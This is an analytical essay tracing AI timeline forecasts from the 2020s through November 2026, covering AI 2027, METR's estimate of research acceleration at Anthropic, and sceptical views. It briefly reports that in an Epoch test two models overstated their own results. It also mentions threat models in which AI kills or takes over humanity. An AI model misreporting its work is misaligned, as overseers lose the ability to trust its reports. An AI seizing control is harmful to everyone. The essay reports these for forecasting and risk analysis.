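| | R = 1.25 | R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 | 1.26 |
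| Time for five doublings | 4.6 months | 10 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7 months | 42 months |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 9 days | 12.1 months |

Software becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven months in the first case and in three and a half years in the second, by which time progress has returned to its old pace of one doubling a year. The first year is unusually fast in both cases, so a few months of rapid progress wouldn't show whether the world was above or below the threshold. The rapid progress in the first case also can't continue for long, since software has some maximum efficiency.

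Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past data that R could well be above 1. In the years those data cover, researchers were also getting more chips for their experiments. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, R for research labour alone is lower.

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden published estimates of about a 60% chance that automated research would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, including the contribution from additional chips. Both probabilities assume that AI has already automated AI research, so neither is a forecast of when that will happen.

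### Estimates after GPT-4

Paul Christiano gave one of the few dated probabilities for something close to the Singularity. In October 2023 he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040. That capability is far beyond human-level AI. Christiano thought AI would be doing human jobs perhaps two years earlier, so his 15% by 2030 implies a similar chance of AI doing human jobs by about 2028. Patel's summary of the episode lists the two percentages as Christiano's "relatively modest timelines" without mentioning the Dyson sphere.

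Christiano got to the lower number by combining several doubts. He gave even odds that a system trained with about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would be as capable as a person in all the ways that matter. He also gave even odds that companies would need a lot of further work to fit such a system into real jobs. That leaves 25%, which he lowered further to allow for delays and deliberate slowdowns. The same reasoning gave him around 60% for 2040, rather than the 40% he had estimated at least six months earlier, probably before he had seen GPT-4. He said he didn't know which he would endorse on reflection. He called all the numbers "pretty made up", and they are better evidence of his general outlook than of how GPT-4 had changed it.

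*AI Timelines* (2023), a written discussion from the following month, examined the causes of disagreement more closely. Oliver Habryka asked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063).

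Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about training. Kokotajlo thought an AI could learn mostly from very short examples, with a small number of long ones at the end. He suggested 100 trillion short examples and 100 million long ones, each lasting a million seconds (nearly twelve days). If a short example lasts one second, the two sets take equal amounts of computation. For a network the size Cotra had assumed in 2020, the total is about 2 × 10^30 operations, roughly 3,500 times fewer than in her medium-horizon calculation.

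By 2023 Cotra agreed that language models plus some tinkering were the most likely route to AGI, but she expected more tinkering. The models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples, and unusual inputs easily caused them to make mistakes. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had imagined. Kokotajlo conceded the last point and said he had wrongly assumed that at least one company would always take the fastest route to AGI. He thought this would delay AGI by a few years at most.

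Erdil objected to the whole approach. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in thirty years and think a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. If, for example, Cotra's view implies an 85% chance of AGI within 40 years, the other half of Erdil's probability must give it only a 15% chance in that time for his overall median to be 40 years. The 27-year gap between his median and Cotra's therefore comes almost entirely from his doubt about the model, and changing the model's inputs wouldn't close it.

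In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that AI able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that computing power for training was growing by about half a power of ten each year, and that better algorithms added about another half. By the end of 2027 this would give roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a clever high-school student. Companies were also learning to turn chatbots into agents that could use a computer and work on long projects. Once AI could do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies might do a decade's worth of work on algorithms in a year or less.

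Aschenbrenner's two steps need separate support. The first extends trends that others can check, although the comparison with schoolchildren is his own impression. The second assumes that R stays above 1 for about seventeen doublings. He called 2027 "strikingly plausible" but gave no median or percentage, and someone who gave it a 20% chance could use the same phrase.

### How *AI 2027* got its date

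*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of automated AI research, came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI the year before and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like". *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents go from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superhuman programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In the "race" ending, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the "slowdown" ending, at least a few people keep control of it.

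The team wrote the story one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, then threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate document, supports the date by estimating when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Such an AI can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, while using little enough computing power for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computers. It doesn't have to choose research topics or come up with ideas, so it falls short of a full AI researcher. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious shortage of chips.

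Their first method used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and recorded which ones AI systems could complete. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the faster rate was based on only a few systems.

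Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Each also gave a probability of at least 40% to a version of the forecast in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They argued that somebody who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. The table shows what their central figures imply, counting from March 2025 and assuming 2,000 hours in a working year.

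| | Horizon needed | Doublings | Date with steady doublings | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 10 working years | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 working months | 10 | End of 2028 | Summer 2027 |

Their simulation then added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracted about a month because companies have better systems than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up the research in the meantime. The last adjustment brought both medians to 2027.

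The second method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and estimated when AI would match the best human scores. It then added time for abilities the tests leave out, such as working with huge amounts of existing code or without outside feedback on whether the result is right. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed to this method. They allowed about 18 months for AI to learn to work without outside feedback, compared with Lifland's 6 and Jurkovic's 3, and about 15 months for unknown obstacles, compared with Lifland's 5.5 and Jurkovic's 3. These figures are months of progress at the 2024 rate.

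| Median year for a superhuman coder | Time-horizon method | RE-Bench method | Overall judgement | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

None of the overall medians was 2027. Lifland put AGI in 2031, a year after the superhuman coder, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. The FutureSearch forecasters wrote in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that superhuman coding was conceivable in 2027, but they expected it to be more than eight years away.

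### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who had gone through the model's code published a long critique of it. The main target was the version with shrinking doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months and each is 10% shorter, infinitely many fit into

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Yudkowsky had used the same kind of sum in 1996. Here the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Another reader had tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The simulation's most likely date was still in 2026, and its median was 2035.

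The physicist also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the 10% without giving a range, although few inputs affected the result more. One of their arguments for accelerating progress, that companies were releasing new systems sooner after training than before, supported the opposite conclusion. The shorter delay makes horizons appear to grow faster than they really do, because the older systems had already existed for months before anyone outside could test them.

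Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critique had found real mistakes, and paid its author $500. They dropped the argument about release dates and apologised for posting a graph online that didn't show a typical run of the model. They did not concede the critique's main point. They thought a forecaster should include factors that probably matter even when there are no data on them, and they knew of no better model. Lifland had already revised the model in May, moving its medians to 2029 and 2030. The revised version still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and a chance above 10% even without any built-in acceleration.

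The reply defends the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility, but it doesn't make the model independent evidence for that claim. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a curve experienced forecasters choose to match their intuition is a different kind of evidence from a trend that gives the date by itself. The METR trend came closest to the second kind. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* called a straight line a great place for a forecast to start. But METR's tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most research lacks, so forecasters still had to guess what time horizon on those tasks would amount to automated research.

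### A most likely year in the title

The year in the title of AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, largely because of the RE-Bench method, but by then the draft was nearly finished and changing every date would have taken a lot of work. Most of the team still considered 2027 or 2028 the single most likely year. When a reader later asked why they hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030, one team member answered that any reasonably likely year was acceptable if they were open about it.

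The way they wrote the story also favours early dates. Suppose a project has six stages, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking seven. If an author always picks the most likely next step, the project in the story will take 12 months. But the chance that all six stages go that quickly is under 5%, and both the most likely total and the median are 22 months. A story in which every event is plausible can therefore move much faster than its authors should expect.

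The scenario's introduction described it as a "best guess" and as one of many possible futures. Over a million people read it within weeks, and many remembered the year in its title. When the team published new estimates at the end of 2025, the magazine Inc reported that an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline. The magazine treated the most likely year for one event as a firm prediction of another, since even in the story's bad ending people survive until 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspapers that made similar mistakes. Some compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. The team admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. The introduction to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo for the careers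 organisation 80,000 Hours also misstates his median at publication, giving 2027 where his own record has 2028.

In a note added to the top of the scenario on 22 November 2025, the team wrote that they didn't know when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year", and that their medians had been somewhat longer. For the previous seven and a half months, readers had to look for the medians in the supporting documents.

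### Longer timelines in a year of fast progress

METR's measurements showed AI improving faster in 2025 than before, yet several forecasters moved their dates later. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, explained how both could be true in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable chance of much faster progress, with the time horizon already at eight hours. That hadn't happened, although companies had greatly increased training by trial and error.

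Greenblatt expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks after about 8.6 doublings, or four years, which is around August 2029. A doubling time of 135 days gives late 2028 and one of 210 days gives the summer of 2030, so the choice of trend moves the date by only about a year either way.

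The larger uncertainty was how long full automation would take once AIs could do month-long test tasks. Greenblatt thought fully automating research engineering would take roughly two more years, and automating AI research completely another 3 to 18 months. Kokotajlo expected a smaller gap. He also gave about a 35% chance that task horizons would grow twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend before reaching a month, compared with Greenblatt's 10% or 15%.

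Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Of the ten points he removed from the period before 2029, he moved five to 2029–2032 and five to 2033 or later. Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance that automated research would produce more than three years of progress in one year. Multiplying this by Greenblatt's 45% gives a 27% chance that AI research is fully automated by the start of 2033 and leads to such a jump. The equivalent figure for more than ten years of progress in one year is 9%.

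Greenblatt was much more doubtful about the official forecast of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the US government that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave this about a 6% chance.

The AI Futures Project also published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI over several years.

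| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

The forecasts in the table are for slightly different events. Kokotajlo's figure for late 2023, for instance, was the date for remote jobs that he had given in the discussion with Cotra and Erdil. But most of the change before 2025 was in Lifland's forecasts. His median came forward by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, while Kokotajlo's moved by no more than two years in either direction. Lifland's reasons included surprisingly good scores on mathematics tests and on RE-Bench. He couldn't fully remember why he had moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thought it was partly because he was spending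 a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines.

The later dates in 2025 were partly due to new evidence. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July because of corrections to the timelines model and a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The experiment also influenced Kokotajlo, who by then gave a 10–20% chance that AI progress would stall for a long time. Lifland changed his forecast again in November because of early results from a replacement model.

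The forecasters also listened to one another. Kokotajlo gave his end-of-2029 median after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose view he recommended and broadly shared. By November, Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which was two years later than his April median and almost the same as his view in 2020.

### A certain outcome without a date

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill every person on Earth. They treat this as close to certain but don't forecast when it will happen, because they consider the timing of new technology hard to predict.

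The book's main claim is therefore a conditional P(doom), not a timeline. If someone puts that probability at 95% and gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that it has killed everyone by then is at most 9.5%. If they give superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by then, the figure is up to 57%. *AI 2027* took almost the opposite approach. It gave detailed probabilities for the date and two endings for what happens afterwards.

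Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and their case doesn't depend on a particular year. They argue that not knowing the date is a reason to act early, as Yudkowsky did in his 2017 essay on fire alarms. But a government would still need at least a rough probability for the next few years to decide how much to give up for a quick agreement rather than a slower but stronger one.

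## December 2025 to November 2026: forecasts revised every few months

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the methods behind *AI 2027* with a new simulation of AI progress. Over the next eleven months the group revised its forecasts three times, each time to earlier dates. The first two revisions mostly reflected improvements in AI coding. The third, in November 2026, followed an outside group's estimate that AI was already greatly speeding up research at Anthropic.

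### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the simulation, which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more of an AI company's coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), when the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the third, AI researchers build Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and then build superintelligence.

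A forecaster enters a range for each uncertain quantity, such as how quickly METR's time horizon doubles and what time horizon an AC needs. The program simulates many futures using values from those ranges and produces a probability curve for each milestone. Forecasters then adjust the curves for anything they think the model leaves out.

The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before then. For example, if full automation is five years away at the normal pace, it will take four years if AI makes progress 25% faster on average along the way, and two and a half if AI makes progress twice as fast.

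Kokotajlo's median for an AC was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

### April 2026: a faster trend in coding

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also came forward by about a year and a half. They gave four main reasons:

- METR had updated its time-horizon measurements. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the new data confirmed the faster trend since 2024, a doubling about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.
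- Three newly tested systems, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one.

The two inputs Kokotajlo changed are enough to explain his new date. If ten doublings remained, they would take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which leaves 34 months. The total reduction is 21 months, slightly more than the actual change in his forecast. About a third of it comes from the shorter required horizon, which was a judgement about what one impressive system implied, not a measurement.

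Opus 4.6 was weaker evidence of a new acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd found that the model was slightly above the existing trend for a 50% success rate and almost exactly on the trend for 80%.

Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, was also surprised. In January she had forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early March METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. But METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best systems, and the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was near 5.3, there had been hardly any progress since January.

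Kokotajlo and his co-authors also considered evidence from outside the tests. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some company researchers they respected also kept saying that automated AI research would come even sooner than Kokotajlo's group expected. The group gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then.

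### August 2026: measuring how much AI helps

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted an alternative to time horizons. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an AC, or whether any finite one did. They also disagreed with other forecasters about how much the trend would speed up, and this could change the forecast date enormously. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

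Uplift was their favourite. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they tracked the uplift minus 1 and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which is May 2028 counting from mid-August 2026. The table shows the results for other values that the authors discussed, counting from the same date.

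| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (full model) | September 2028 |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR experiment) | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of that range) | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo based his estimate of 2 on several sources of evidence, including a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI sped up AI research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7. Coding had presumably gained more. METR thought its experiment in the table had underestimated uplift, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff survey in the table probably overestimated it. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier use of such a survey, METR (2026)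 criticised the sample size and wording, and noted that people find such questions very hard to answer accurately. In response to a similar worry, Kokotajlo argued that a steady bias would matter less for the trend than for the level, since the surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

The three methods gave similar dates for an AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. However, the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute an AC needs. They share the rest of the simulation, so an error there would affect all three dates.

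The new forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible.

| Automated Coder | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. But Kokotajlo's expected wait had fallen by about 11 months in four and a half months, from roughly 26 months in April to 15 in August. He gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

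### METR's investigation at Anthropic

These forecasts changed because of evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

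METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into a single score. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account from 新智元, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The ratio of these rates is METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold increase in the pace (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

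The estimate depended on how METR analysed the tests, including how it judged their difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included AI systems from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its systems were less tuned to the tests than other companies'. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

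METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", although other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but employees had seen "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

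AP (2026) simplified the finding, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly describes the central estimate, but METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks and was unsure how closely this progress matched progress on ordinary work.

### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report. They estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. This figure can be reproduced from Anthropic's overall rate of progress, which at 1.9 times the earlier rate gives 0.9 years of extra progress each year. If AI causes 80% of that extra progress, it adds 0.72 years, for a speed-up of 1.72.

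The next table applies the same 80% to METR's other figures.

| METR's estimate of the overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 (other analyses) | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 1.3 to 3 (METR's broader judgement) | 1.2 to 2.6 |

The estimated speed-up also depends on AI's share of the acceleration. If AI causes only 55% of it, which is still a majority, the main estimate is a speed-up of 1.5.

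The 1.9 is also an average for the year since October 2025, while the 80% describes October 2026. AI's current effect could therefore be larger than 1.7 if progress sped up throughout the year, or smaller if much of the gain came from a single jump. The Less Wrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the data well. Taking 80% of that acceleration gives a speed-up of 1.5.

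The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the record of public models alone could be explained by a single jump, Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. METR's data on unreleased models did not fit that explanation, but outsiders can't test those models.

### What researchers would have to gain

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires far more than a 1.7-fold speed-up of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the case in which AI doubles the overall rate:

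1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must more than double their rate. The required factor is 3 if algorithms used to supply half of the progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms. That makes it 4 to 9.
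3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the new rate. Cotra's rough estimate was a factor of 10.

She compared this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That tenfold speedup is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported informally, although METR had warned in May that such reports were unreliable.

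Cotra argued that progress could speed up extremely quickly if the gain continues to grow with AI's abilities. She wrote in her post's subtitle that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. That timeline depended on the acceleration compounding, so it isn't comparable with her 2022 median of 2040 for transformative AI. She had not worked on METR's report or seen the redacted evidence.

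Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. The company had just told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed an early warning threshold.

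### Why an outcome with a 4% chance moved the forecast

In August, the model had produced a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. Kokotajlo's team calculated that reality was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story on this measure. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

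The forecast used the August model but kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, fewer than 4% of the total. In most of these, AI acquired research taste early and its help with research grew quickly, so their dates were very different from those of the full set. Their median date for a SAR was February 2027.

Adding the requirement that the speed-up be only 1.2 in May 2026 moved that date later. An increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the speed-up was growing even faster in most of the futures that had to match only the November figure.

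They compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift that staff reported | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
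| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method matters because it doesn't require progress to accelerate further. If AI kept improving at the recent rate, it would still probably reach a SAR by the end of 2027. Davidson's model, by contrast, assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The methods rely heavily on data from one company. The method based on staff reports gives the latest date, even though staff may exaggerate.

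All the forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland must have changed his mind most. In August his median for an AC had been January 2030, and he could not have expected a SAR sooner than that, because a company that can rely on AI researchers alone no longer needs human programmers. His expected date for a SAR therefore moved more than two years earlier in under three months.

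The authors were less sure what had gone wrong with their model. They considered different input values and changes to its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. The first explanation they listed concerned coding by AI that is nearly an AC. This fits the model's December change, which delayed its dates largely because the authors expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

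Their uncertainty about the cause also weakens the case for the February date. Choosing the few simulations that match a surprising result is reasonable if the model describes the world correctly and the inputs were unlucky. If the model's structure is wrong, those simulations may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and then predict later progress badly.

METR's estimate could also be mistaken. Suppose someone starts with a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7. If METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a result when it was true and a 10% chance when it was false, the report raises the probability only to 25%. If the chance of reporting it when it was false was 1%, the probability rises to 77%. The forecasters' large revision makes sense if they trusted METR's investigation much more than the model that had produced the 4% figure.

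### Other forecasts in November

Mowshowitz had changed his views only slightly after METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027, when it was only a realistic possibility. Small differences in how quickly progress speeds up can change the date a great deal, so a good plan should still work if the crucial events come later.

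Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and was interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said very rapid progress was close and called for a pause until security and methods for controlling AI were much better. This doesn't conflict with his 2018 argument for a gradual takeoff, which gave no date.

Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing that view. Ege Erdil remained more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate on Patel's podcast.

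| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, but "not so far under" |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to a SAR | Expected by the end of 2028, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
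| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The disagreement between Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project is smaller than it looks. If one person gives a SAR in 2027 a 45% chance and another gives it 60%, only the second would call it likely, but both would have similar reasons to prepare.

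Erdil's position was clearly different, but it had also moved. In November 2023 his median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was about 2063. His later forecast was for full automation, which is at least as demanding, so his median had moved at least 23 years earlier in three years. Although he was one of the more sceptical forecasters, he now gave a substantial chance to an intelligence explosion within about two years.

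### Evidence for a slower course

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one it hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

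This is consistent with METR's estimate, because people may work much faster when AI writes their code and runs their experiments, even if it rarely has an important idea. An AC could do that coding and experimental work, but a SAR must also come up with important ideas. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a SAR in 2027 than against a large speed-up in 2026. It is unclear how strong the evidence is, because the test covered only one research problem and older public models.

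The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable doing so. One of his objections was that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, while he thought extra computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. By Cotra's calculation, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires a 6.25-fold gain from researchers if experiments have no extra computing power. The required gain falls to about 3.1-fold if experiments have twice the computing power that the old trend would have provided.

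Tadepalli also objected to the step from a SAR to TED-AI. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still need data from law, medicine or business to outperform experts in those fields, and that data could take a long time to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't change anyone's view of this step. A sceptic could accept everything in the report, including a SAR in 2027, and still expect TED-AI much later.

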